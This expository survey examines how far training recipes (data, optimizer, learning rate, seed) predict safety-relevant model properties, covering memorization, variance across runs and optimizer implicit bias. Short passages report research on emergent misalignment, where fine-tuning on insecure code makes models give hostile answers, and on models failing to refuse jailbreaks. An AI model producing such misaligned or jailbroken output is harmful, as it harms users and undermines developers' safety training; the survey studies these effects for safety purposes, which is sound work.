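# Whether Training Details Can Predict Safety-Relevant Properties of Trained Models

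## Training recipes, runs and what counts as a prediction

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. Computers set the weights by following a training recipe, in which developers specify the data, the design of the network, the rule for adjusting the weights and many smaller settings. Researchers disagree about how well anyone can predict a model's safety from its recipe, for instance whether the model will recite private text from its training data or keep refusing dangerous requests after a customer trains it further. The answer matters to developers, who would like to know before paying for the training, and to auditors, who may see the training documentation but not the model.

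### How a language model is made

Training starts from random weights. In the first and usually longest stage, pretraining, the model receives batches of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its predictions are scored by the loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so confident mistakes raise the loss the most. Calculus then gives the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little. An optimizer uses the gradient to make a small update to all the weights, called a step. After enough steps, the result is what the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls a base model, which is generally not yet suited to any specific application.

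*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents this process in unusual detail for six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Pretraining the largest, which has about 375 billion weights, took 450,000 steps and 15.1 trillion tokens. A further stage, mid-training, kept the same next-token objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material and extended the length of text the model can handle at once.

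Training after pretraining is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of demonstrations, such as good answers to users' questions or refusals of harmful ones. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempt, a checking program or a second model scores it, and the optimizer makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers usually fine-tune first, but the K2 Team fine-tuned its largest model last. It trained five copies by reinforcement learning in five domains, merged their weights into one model, and then fine-tuned that model. Customers often fine-tune models further themselves, and much of the safety evidence concerns the effects of that extra fine-tuning.

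### What the recipe fixes and what it leaves to chance

For the pretraining of the 375-billion-weight model, the main entries in the recipe were these.

| Choice | What it controls | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The text and the proportions of its kinds | Web text, code, mathematics, scientific and multilingual text |
| Architecture | The shape of the network | 61 layers, most of them divided into 192 specialised blocks, of which a router picks 8 for each token |
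| Optimizer | The rule that turns gradients into updates | AdamW |
| Learning rate | The size of each update | Peak of 0.00014 |
| Learning-rate decay | The planned reduction of that size | None in pretraining; down to a tenth of the peak in mid-training |
| Batch size | The amount of text behind each update | 33.6 million tokens |
| Length | The number of updates | 450,000 |

Fine-tuning recipes have similar entries on a far smaller scale. They often give the length in epochs, or passes through the dataset, and they state whether training updates every weight or uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. *EvoLM* (2025) shortens such recipes to one-line labels. One label begins with 1B, for a billion parameters (another word for weights), and ends with 100Kep1-100Kep16, which means fine-tuning on 100,000 examples for one epoch, then reinforcement learning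 on 100,000 examples for sixteen. The label omits the optimizer and the seed.

The seed is the number from which the software generates its random choices, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data. Nobody can tell from a seed's value what a run will produce, so *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) defines a recipe as everything that determines the outcome of training except the random draw: the starting model, the data, the procedure and its settings, the software, and a policy that states which sources of randomness may vary. A run is one execution of the recipe with a fresh seed, and it produces a checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights.

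On this definition, a recipe R is a probability distribution over checkpoints. Choi and his co-authors write h ~ R, meaning that the checkpoint h is one sample from R. A released model is then a single sample, and its test results describe that sample. If a developer trains three models and publishes the best, anyone who reruns the recipe once should expect a worse model, because the published one comes from the best-of-three distribution rather than from R. Publishing the seed may not let others reproduce the model, since the same seed can give a different model on other hardware or software versions.

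Large runs also depart from their written plans. While pretraining its largest model, the K2 Team used a monitor that returned the run to a saved checkpoint if ten steps in a row had a loss above 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2. A recipe can include a rule like that, but engineers also intervened by hand. Near step 199,500, the loss kept jumping at almost the same place after each restart, until they got the run past it by going back to step 196,000. Over all of pretraining, the run returned to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one 40 times. A second team with the same written plan would probably have made different decisions at some of those points, so for models of this size "the same recipe" is an approximation.

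### The properties at stake

The safety-relevant properties in the evidence are measurable traits of a checkpoint, and the measurements vary in quality.

- Extractable memorization is the reproduction of training text. Researchers give the model the opening of a training passage and check whether it generates the rest exactly, or they compute the probability that it assigns to the rest; *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) defines both versions. A match alone proves little if the passage is short and easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, found that a 32-billion-parameter model completed ten-token endings from Wikipedia text outside its training data about 24% as often as endings from text inside it, and they require a comparison with such unseen text before anyone claims memorization.
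- Refusal of harmful requests is a matter of counting. Researchers send the model a fixed set of such requests, sometimes wrapped in a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the safety training), and record how often it complies. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) uses the harmfulness score of one such set, SORRY-Bench.
- Misaligned answers are harmful or hostile replies to questions that did not invite them. The main case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code brings on bad answers about everything else. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, had each model complete 240 neutral sentence openings three times, let a second model grade the completions from 0 to 10, and compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with copies fine-tuned on secure code. Two different grading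 models agreed only moderately on a sample of 100 completions.
- Retention after fine-tuning is how much of its earlier training a model keeps. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, fine-tune each base model at many learning rates and plot the loss on the new task against the loss on pretraining text. A good base model reaches a low value of one without a high value of the other.
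- Robustness is performance on inputs that differ systematically from the training data, such as sums with more digits than any in training.

### Four kinds of prediction

"Predictable from the recipe" can mean several things, and success at one of them is often weak evidence for another.

The most demanding forecast gives the value of a property in one particular model, for example that a planned checkpoint will give misaligned answers to 12% of the test questions. Developers already come close to this for average loss. Four of the models in *K2-Horizon* were trained on the same 22-trillion-token corpus, with settings scaled to their size. Their loss curves nearly matched after the team divided each by its final value, which forces the curves to agree only at the end. But loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, so it can come out as predicted even when some rarer behaviour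 does not.

A forecaster can instead predict how the property is distributed over runs. The forecast might give the average and spread, or the probability that a run misses a required standard, which Choi and his co-authors want developers to report. The shape of the distribution also matters. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds with the same data and settings, and tested them on longer numbers than any they had trained on. At many network sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that managed the longer sums and one that mostly failed. In such cases, the average over both clusters describes a model that the recipe seldom produces, and no single value is a sensible forecast.

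Often a developer only needs to know which of two recipes will give the safer model. This can be an easier question, but developers usually answer it by running each recipe once and comparing the results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) points out that this assumes a second run of the first recipe would return the same score. When the project changed only the seed, the spread between runs was roughly twice the error bar that evaluators normally quote. Rankings can also change from one setting to another. Li and colleagues compared base models trained with two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, and found that their order after fine-tuning reversed as the token–parameter ratio (the number of pretraining tokens per weight) increased.

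The least ambitious forecast predicts only the direction of an effect, such as that a property will tend to increase when a setting does. Schreiber and Goldstein report that larger models were more prone to emergent misalignment, with a correlation of 0.67. Knowing this would help someone choose which models to watch, but it would be less useful for predicting a single run, because three of their twelve open models showed a significant effect with one seed but not with the other.

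Anyone who knew the full distribution for every recipe could work out the rankings and the directions from it, but not the other way around. The spread of a recipe's distribution limits how accurate a forecast for one model can be, and a standard identity in probability theory gives the exact limit.

### How much a recipe can explain

Let S be the measured property, say the percentage of misaligned answers, and let R be the recipe, drawn from some collection of recipes. The law of total variance states that

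Var(S) = Var(E[S | R]) + E[Var(S | R)].

Here E[S | R] is the average of S over all runs of a given recipe, and Var(S | R) is the variance among those runs. The total variance of S is the variance between the recipes' averages plus the average variance within recipes, E[Var(S | R)]. If forecasts are judged by squared error, the best forecast that uses the recipe alone is the recipe's own average, and its expected squared error is E[Var(S | R)]. Any other forecast f(R) adds E[(E[S | R] − f(R))²] to that error. Better theory or more experiments can reduce only this added error, at best to zero.

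In an invented example, a developer tosses a coin to choose between two recipes and trains one model with the chosen recipe. Models from recipe A give misaligned answers to 10% of the test questions on average, and models from recipe B to 14%. For both recipes, the standard deviation across seeds is 3 percentage points. The overall average is 12%, and each recipe's average is 2 points away from it, so the variance between recipes is 2² = 4. The variance within recipes is 3² = 9. The total variance is 13, and the recipe explains 4/13 of it, or about 31%. A forecaster who doesn't know which recipe was chosen will guess 12% and have a typical (root-mean-square) error of √13, or about 3.6 points. One who knows the recipe and its exact average will still have a typical error of 3 points.

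The same numbers are more useful for ranking the recipes. Recipe B is definitely worse on average, and if results are normally distributed, one run of B will give more misaligned answers than one run of A about 83% of the time. A researcher who ran each recipe once would therefore rank them wrongly about one time in six.

The share explained depends heavily on which recipes are in the collection. Adding a third, equally likely recipe with an average of 40% and the same seed-to-seed spread raises the share from 31% to about 95%, although a forecast for any single run is no more accurate. These percentages are therefore hard to compare across experiments, and the spread within a recipe, in points, is often more useful. That spread can also differ between recipes. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports five retrainings of an image generator under each of two recipes. The training seed accounted for 6%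 of the variance in the rate of unsafe images when the training data included some unsafe pictures, and for 55% when it included none.

Part of the variance within recipes comes from testing rather than training. A model that samples its answers from its own probabilities will score slightly differently each time it is tested. Collecting more answers reduces that noise, but measuring how much training itself varies requires more training runs. Forecasters outside the company usually know only part of the recipe, and the details they don't know add to the variance they can't explain.

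Estimates of how much each source of variation contributes to differences in real safety properties are still rough. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how often 150 small models failed to refuse. They attribute 49% of the variance to the pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed, but the interval for the data's share runs from 12% to 70%.

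Researchers have kept the data constant, changed only the optimizer, the learning rate or the seed, and obtained models that differ in ways that matter for safety. By contrast, James Betker, then at OpenAI, argued in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023) that a model's behaviour depends only on its dataset, given enough weights and training time.

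## The case that data decides what a model learns

Betker drew his conclusion from almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. In a short blog post in June 2023, he wrote that his training runs kept producing similar results. Large image generators built from convolutional networks produced the same images as those built from transformers, and models that produce an image piece by piece matched models that refine the whole image at once. He concluded that architecture, optimizer and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) only affect how efficiently a developer uses computing power to approximate the dataset. He added that names like "ChatGPT" and "Claude" refer to a dataset, not a set of weights. The post contains no measurements, but Willison (2024) quoted most of it on his blog ten months later.

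On a strong reading of Betker's post, which matches its wording ("nothing else"), only the dataset affects behaviour. Two recipes with the same data would then have the same average for every property, and reruns of either recipe would show no spread. This would be very useful if true, because a forecaster could ignore most of the recipe. On a weak reading, the other choices matter less than the data, and a forecaster still has to find out how much they matter.

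Betker's claim is hard to refute because he did not say how many weights or how much training time would be enough. A defender can always reply that two models differ because one needed longer training. For diffusion models, the kind of image generator he mentioned, theory describes what unlimited training would produce, and developers don't want that result.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the software adds random noise to an image and the network estimates the clean version. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. If the training images are y₁, …, y_N and the noise has standard deviation σ, the estimate that minimises the training loss for a noisy image x is

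x̂ = Σ wᵢ yᵢ, with weights wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2σ²) that add up to 1.

This is a weighted average of the training images, with the most weight on those closest to x. The formula depends only on the data and the noise level, so the strong reading is true by construction at this minimum. But a model that reached it would generate near-copies of its training images.

In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) trained diffusion models on 2,048 to 16,384 small photographs. The time before the models began copying the photographs grew in proportion to the size of the dataset. With a large dataset, any realistic run ends long before copying begins. Practical diffusion models therefore produce new images partly because training stops before the data alone would determine the result. Larger models began copying sooner, while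 smaller batches and higher learning rates brought the generated images closer to real ones at the best point in training.

### Diffusion models that produce the same image

A diffusion model can generate a picture without any randomness after the initial noise, so researchers can give two models the same noise and compare the pictures. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* with seven models, all trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The models differed in architecture, training procedure, the way of adding noise and the method of removing it. Two pictures counted as a match if a copy-detection network gave them a similarity above 0.6. Over 10,000 starting noises, even the least similar pair of models matched about 70% of the time.

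This is close to a controlled version of Betker's anecdote, and it largely supports his claim. However, that pair of models' pictures still fell below the threshold for about 30% of starting noises, and none of the comparisons isolates the optimizer or the learning rate. Agreement also depended on the amount of data. Models trained on few images matched because they all copied the same training set, while models trained on many images matched even though they produced new pictures. Agreement was weaker at sizes in between, although the models still had identical data.

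GANs and VAEs, two older kinds of image generator, did not show the effect. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that these models fail to capture the distribution of the training images. The result is weaker evidence against Betker than it seems, because two GANs could learn the same distribution but assign its images to different noises. In a diffusion model with a fixed noise-removal method, by contrast, the learned distribution determines which noise gives which image.

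In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) kept the architecture and training procedure constant and changed the data. They trained two networks on separate subsets of a collection of celebrity faces, with no image in common. With up to 100 images per subset, each network reproduced its own training faces. With 1,000, the networks often generated distorted versions of training faces. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces from the same noise, and these no longer resembled images in either training set.

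If models with no training images in common can end up nearly the same, then "the dataset" in Betker's claim has to mean the distribution the images came from rather than the particular files. Knowing the distribution may be enough to predict what a typical generated face looks like, but it doesn't help predict whether a model will reproduce one person's photograph, because that depends on which files the model was trained on.

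Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the convergence to inductive biases as well as the data. Inductive biases are the restrictions that the architecture and the optimization place on what a network will learn. On photographs, their networks removed noise by breaking each image into wave-like patterns that follow its contours and shrinking the weak ones. The researchers then trained networks on artificial images for which these patterns are not the best choice. These networks came close to the best possible method but still used some of the wave-like patterns, even though nothing in the new data favored them. So two networks may converge partly because they have the same bias, and an experiment that compares only similar networks can't separate the effect of that bias from the effect of the data.

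### Data and the relation between losses

For language models, the most direct test is *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 6,000 checkpoints. The researchers measured each checkpoint's loss on general text, Lₓ, and its loss on the correct answers to standard test questions, L_y. Both usually fall during training, and the checkpoints from one set-up lie close to a curve of the form

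L_y ≈ K (Lₓ − Eₓ)^κ + E_y.

Here Eₓ and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on that data could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. The researchers changed one part of the recipe at a time and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve a long way. Changing the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) or the architecture moved it slightly, and changing the model's size, the length of its input or the optimizer settings hardly moved it.

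They compared two architectures, Llama (a transformer) and Mamba (a state-space model, which carries information forward in a compressed running summary). Each model had about 420 million parameters and had been trained on about 8 billion tokens. The two models had almost equal losses on held-out text from their own pretraining source.

| Pretraining data | Architecture | Average loss on five tests | MMLU (exam questions) | ARC-Easy (school science) |
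|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 4.04 | 2.24 | 5.73 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.88 | 2.14 | 5.27 |
| C4 (general web text) | Llama | 4.78 | 5.33 | 6.25 |
| C4 | Mamba | 4.75 | 5.04 | 6.34 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part (mixed sources) | Llama | 4.68 | 4.46 | 5.96 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | Mamba | 4.70 | 4.51 | 6.07 |

On exam questions, switching from FineWeb-Edu to C4 more than doubles the loss, while switching architecture changes it very little. On school science questions, though, switching from Llama to Mamba with FineWeb-Edu as the data lowers the loss by 0.46, twice as much as the 0.23 increase from training Llama on The Pile instead. Some of that difference may be noise, since the comparison doesn't report the spread across seeds. Even so, the dominance of data is clearer in the average across tests than on every individual test.

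"The same" here means only that two models with equal loss on general text have about equal loss on the tests. The rest of the recipe still affects how far along the curve a run gets on a given budget. The optimizer test was also narrow. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried two learning rates, two schedules and two strengths of weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero). They also tried the older Adam optimizer, but most of those runs failed to converge and they left them out. The remaining runs all used AdamW, so they don't show what happens under the Muon optimizer.

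The researchers mention possible exceptions. Some public models did not fit the expected curve, perhaps because they use the same weights to embed tokens and to predict them. Earlier work that added layers to a network during training had also found a markedly different relation between loss and test accuracy. The researchers leave open whether models on the same curve work alike internally or behave alike.

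### Whether internal representations converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared the internal representations of different models. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input on the way to its output. To compare two networks, the researchers found each input's nearest neighbours in both and counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. Among 78 vision models with different architectures, training objectives and datasets, those that solved more tasks in a benchmark had representations that were more alike. The researchers then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the images.

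"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that large, capable models are becoming more similar because they are all approaching one statistical model of reality. It argues that a network that must solve many tasks has fewer solutions open to it, that a larger network is more likely to contain the best one, and that deep networks tend towards simple solutions. This fits poorly with Betker's claim, because nobody held the data constant and models with quite different data still became more similar. The tendency towards simple solutions is also a property of networks and their training, so it can't count as an effect of data alone.

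Part of the argument is mathematical, and assumes an idealised world and a network trained to learn which observations occur together. After this training, the similarity between the network's representations of events a and b equals log[P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] plus a constant, where P(a,b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. That quantity is the same whether the network sees pictures or text, provided each picture or text captures the event completely, but Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and text don't.

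They also point out that the match between language and vision models reached only 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1. With lists of ten neighbours, this means the models share fewer than two on average. Two unrelated representations of 1,024 items would share about 1% of their neighbours, so 0.16 is far above chance but far below a perfect match.

Other similarity measures are less trustworthy. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common scores for the overall geometry of two representations rise as networks get wider, even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances at a high score. To correct for both effects, Gröger et al. repeatedly shuffled the captions so they no longer matched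 the images, recomputed the best match after each shuffle, and treated the score that only 5% of shuffles exceeded as the new zero.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Linear CKA, a standard geometric score, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score that Huh and his co-authors had relied on stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that better models increasingly place the same items near each other but do not converge on the distances between items.

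More philosophically minded critics ask what the models are supposed to be converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports no consensus on this, and finds a link between performance and similarity only when similarity is measured by the nearest-neighbour score. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation, arguing that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations between networks cannot establish what a representation is about, because an internal state that correlates with one feature of the world will usually correlate with others too.

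For safety, the gap between representation and behaviour matters more than any of this. Two models could represent a request for a poison recipe identically, yet one could refuse it while the other complies. Huh and colleagues suggest that false statements should become rarer with scale if models are approaching an accurate picture of reality and the data is rich enough. This prediction about models' knowledge doesn't cover the many safety-relevant properties that concern how models use it.

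### From ordinary inputs to rare ones

All of these experiments measure similarity on fairly ordinary inputs, while jailbreaks and other attacks are rare or deliberately strange. If two models give different answers to a fraction δ of ordinary inputs, and a fraction p of those inputs are of some particular kind, the models can differ on up to a fraction δ/p of that kind, or on all of it if p is no larger than δ. For example, if they differ on 1% of inputs and 0.1% of inputs are jailbreaks, they could differ on every jailbreak. For an attack that never occurs in ordinary use, the rate of disagreement on ordinary inputs doesn't limit how much the models can differ.

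There is some evidence that the similarity between models weakens on unusual inputs, though a defender might say it would be odd for all the disagreement to be concentrated there. When Zhang and colleagues used their diffusion models to fill in missing parts of images, convolutional models still agreed with one another, as did transformers, but agreement between the two groups dropped notably. They suggest two possible explanations, neither of which they tested. The task may give the networks inputs unlike those in training, or the networks' gradients, which the method uses along with their outputs, may differ even where the outputs match. Either explanation would count against the strong reading, since attackers look for unusual inputs and often use gradients to find them.

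The addition networks of Zhao, Qin and colleagues differed on longer sums because of the seed alone, which makes them a cleaner counterexample, though a small one. For jailbreaks, Chang, Kuo and colleagues roughly estimate that data accounts for about half of the variance, which fits the weak reading much better than the strong one.

Defenders of the data view reply that, in practice, most developers choose from a few well-tested optimizers and keep the settings within a conventional range, while their datasets differ enormously, so most of the large differences between real models will come from data. In discussing their own results, Mayilvahanan and colleagues grant that an unusual optimization method might behave differently, but they don't consider optimizer settings a main driver within normal practice. Fine-tuning also gives the reply some support. When Schreiber and Goldstein compared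 fine-tuning on insecure and secure code, the data was the intended difference, and for some models it was enough to produce significantly more misaligned answers.

Someone who wants to know why two companies' models behave differently, or to change how a model behaves, should probably start with the data. But the reply depends on developers' other choices falling within a narrow range, and it would weaken if they adopted optimizers that differ more from AdamW. It also doesn't much help an engineer who plans to keep the dataset and change the optimizer, because the data cannot explain any difference between the resulting model and the original.

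## What theory says about how the optimizer selects a solution

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same data with the same training loss, but they may give different answers on other inputs. The setting a run reaches depends on where the weights start and how the optimizer moves them, so changing the optimizer can produce a different model from the same dataset.

Theorists know the most about how the optimizer selects a solution in linear models, which multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studies linear models with fewer training examples than weights. Each example gives one equation for the weights to satisfy, so if there is any solution, there are infinitely many.

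When gradient descent trains a linear model on squared error, it is possible to work out exactly which solution it reaches. The gradient is a weighted sum of the training examples, so gradient descent can only move the weights in directions made up of those examples. Only one zero-error solution is reachable that way, the one closest to the starting weights in ordinary (Euclidean) distance. The learning rate and batch size don't change the solution as long as training converges. To predict it, a forecaster would need to know only the data, the starting weights and that the optimizer is gradient descent.

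### The update rules

Write g for the gradient and η for the learning rate. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient:

w ← w − ηg.

SGD does the same with a gradient from a random batch. Sign descent keeps only the sign of each entry, so every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount:

w ← w − η sign(g).

Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. It updates the weights w by w ← w − ηm/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. If both averages hold only the latest gradient g and ε is zero, then m/√v = g/|g|, which is the sign of g, and Adam becomes sign descent. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) uses this simplified Adam in its theory. AdamW is Adam with weight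 decay.

Muon works on whole matrices of weights. Any gradient matrix G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and Vᵀ only rotate or reflect and Σ holds the singular values, the amounts by which G stretches its input in different directions. With exact orthogonalization and no momentum (carry-over from earlier updates), Muon sets every non-zero singular value to 1:

W ← W − ηUVᵀ.

All three rules take the step that reduces the loss fastest for a given step size, but they measure that size differently. Gradient descent uses Euclidean length, sign descent uses the largest change to any single weight, and Muon uses the largest singular value of the change to a weight matrix.

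### An example with two weights

Suppose the only training example is x = (2, 1) with target 2, and both weights start at zero. The loss is

L(w) = ½(2w₁ + w₂ − 2)²,

and any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 bring it to zero. The gradient is the error, 2w₁ + w₂ − 2, times (2, 1).

At the start the error is −2 and the gradient is (−4, −2). With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves to (0.4, 0.2), then (0.6, 0.3), then (0.7, 0.35), halving the error each time. The first weight is always twice the second, so the weights have the form c(2, 1). The error is zero when 5c = 2, so gradient descent converges to (0.8, 0.4).

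Sign descent raises both weights by 0.1 at each step, because both gradient entries are negative. The output is 1.8 at (0.6, 0.6) and 2.1 at (0.7, 0.7), so the weights start to alternate between those two points. If the learning rate then shrinks towards zero, they settle at about (0.667, 0.667), where the output is 2.

| | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.667, 0.667) |
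| Output on (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Output on (4, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| Output on (1, −2) | 0 | −0.667 |
| Euclidean length of the weights | 0.894 | 0.943 |
| Largest weight | 0.8 | 0.667 |

Both models have zero training error and give the same output for every multiple of x, so a test set made of such multiples would not distinguish them. They give different outputs for (1, −2), which is at right angles to x, a direction the training data contains no information about.

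The starting weights matter in the same way. If gradient descent starts at (0.1, −0.2), the model's initial output on x is still zero, so the updates are the same as before and training ends at (0.9, 0.2). This model also fits the data perfectly, but its output on (1, −2) is 0.5. A different seed could cause this difference without any change to the recipe.

Here each optimizer found the zero-error solution that is smallest by its own measure, but this doesn't always happen with squared error. Gunasekar and colleagues give an example with two data points and three weights, in which they measured step size in another way. The final weights depended on the learning rate, and even with infinitely small steps they were not the smallest solution by that measure. So a forecaster can't always predict the solution just from knowing which optimizer was used.

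### Which margin the optimizer maximizes

Classifiers usually train on a logarithmic loss rather than squared error. Suppose a linear classifier labels an input by the sign of w·x, and some weights label every training example correctly. The data is then called separable. Making those weights larger always lowers the loss further, so the loss never quite reaches zero and the weights grow without limit. Only their direction affects the labels. The theorems describe that direction using the margin:

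margin(w) = the smallest value of yᵢ(w·xᵢ) / ‖w‖ over the training examples,

where yᵢ is the correct label, +1 or −1, and ‖w‖ is the size of the weights. The direction with the largest margin depends on how one measures that size. For a single positive example at (2, 1), it is (2, 1) if size means Euclidean length, and (1, 1) if size means the largest weight. These are the directions from the two-weight example, and they give opposite labels to the point (1, −1.5).

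Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that from any starting point, gradient descent approaches the direction with the largest Euclidean margin. As the weights grow, each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its margin. Eventually, nearly all the gradient comes from the examples closest to the decision boundary, which determine the final direction. Gunasekar and colleagues extended the result to any method that takes the steepest step under some measure of size. With an exponential loss and small enough steps, such a method maximizes the margin under that measure.

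Later work covers Adam and Muon. All results in this table assume a linear model, separable data and gradients computed on the full dataset.

| Optimizer | Measure of size in the final margin | Learning rate | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean length | Constant, below a stability limit | Smooth loss with an exponential tail |
| Adam with ε = 0 | Largest weight | Decreasing | No zero entries in the first gradient; m has no longer a memory than v |
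| Adam with ε > 0 | Euclidean length | Decreasing | m has no longer a memory than v |
| Muon, exact | Largest singular value | Decreasing | Exact orthogonalization at every step |
| Muon, as usually implemented | Euclidean length of all the entries | Constant and small | Fixed number of approximation rounds; ε > 0 |

The result for exact Muon comes from *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025). *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the results for exact Muon and for Adam without ε to some non-linear networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. The extended result is weaker because it shows only that training tends towards solutions that meet the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, and these may not have the largest margin.

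The table lists two different answers for Adam because ε matters only once the gradients are very small. While the gradients are large compared with ε, Adam behaves much like sign descent. Once they fall well below ε, dividing by √v + ε is nearly the same as dividing by ε, and Adam behaves like gradient descent. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) derives how long each phase lasts. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps, the updates start to resemble gradient descent after a time that grows only as the square of log(1/ε). But the classifier takes far longer to turn towards the Euclidean solution, and that time grows as a power of 1/ε. The usual value of ε is 10⁻⁸, so a run of realistic length could easily end while the "largest weight" description still fits better.

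The implementation also matters for Muon. Exact orthogonalization takes a lot of compute, so the standard version approximates it with five rounds of a polynomial formula and adds an ε of 10⁻⁷. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that this version eventually selects the same direction as gradient descent. They also give a matrix version of the two-weight example, in which the only data point is a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The ratio of the two diagonal weights is 2 under gradient descent, 1 under exact Muon, and between 0.56 and 0.75 under the five-round approximation with ε set to zero.

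Their theorem may have little bearing on real training, though. For logistic loss, it requires a learning rate below 4ε/(R²u), where R is the size of the largest example and u is the most that the polynomial can magnify a singular value. For the standard polynomial, u is at least 3.4445⁵, or about 485. With R = 1 and the usual ε, the learning rate would have to be less than one billionth. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in simulations with an exponential loss and a learning rate of 0.05, Wu and colleagues still saw the ratio approach 2. Either way, knowing only that a recipe uses Muon isn't enough to apply the right theorem.

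Adam's "largest weight" tendency also depends on using the full dataset for each update. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) reports that Adam loses this tendency when each update uses a single example, and proves that it reaches the Euclidean solution instead on some structured datasets.

These results all describe the limit of very long training, which training may approach very slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that under gradient descent the training loss falls as 1/t, while the distance from the final direction generally falls only as 1/log t. The classifier can therefore keep changing long after the training loss is close to zero, and loss alone can be a misleading measure of how its behaviour changes. When they trained an image classifier, its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% after 50 epochs to 8.9% after 4,000, although its loss on those images more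 than doubled because larger weights made the remaining mistakes more confident.

### Sharpness and the learning rate

The learning rate can also limit which solutions are reachable. Sharpness is how steeply the loss curves around the weights, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. Consider a single weight with loss ½λ(w − w\*)², a parabola with its minimum at w\* and curvature λ. One step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by a constant:

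new distance = (1 − ηλ) × old distance.

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ < 2/η. At higher curvature, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With many weights, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector, and the most sharply curved direction sets the limit. Gradient descent can therefore settle stably at a minimum only if the minimum's sharpness is at most 2/η.

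In the two-weight example, the sharpness is 5 everywhere, so gradient descent converges with any learning rate below 0.4 and the condition can't favor one solution over another. It can when sharpness varies between solutions. Suppose a model multiplies its input by u and then by v, with loss ½(uv − 1)². Every pair with uv = 1 has zero loss and a sharpness of u² + v², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16 at (4, 0.25). A learning rate of 0.2 limits sharpness to 10, so training can't settle at (4, 0.25), but lowering the rate to 0.1 raises the limit to 20 and makes both solutions stable.

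So a lower learning rate permits sharper solutions but doesn't force training towards them. A run that starts near (1, 1) will end near there at either rate. In this model, the sharper solution computes the same function as the flatter one, so a forecaster can't predict a model's behavior from sharpness alone. In larger networks, solutions of different sharpness may behave differently, but showing this would require separate evidence.

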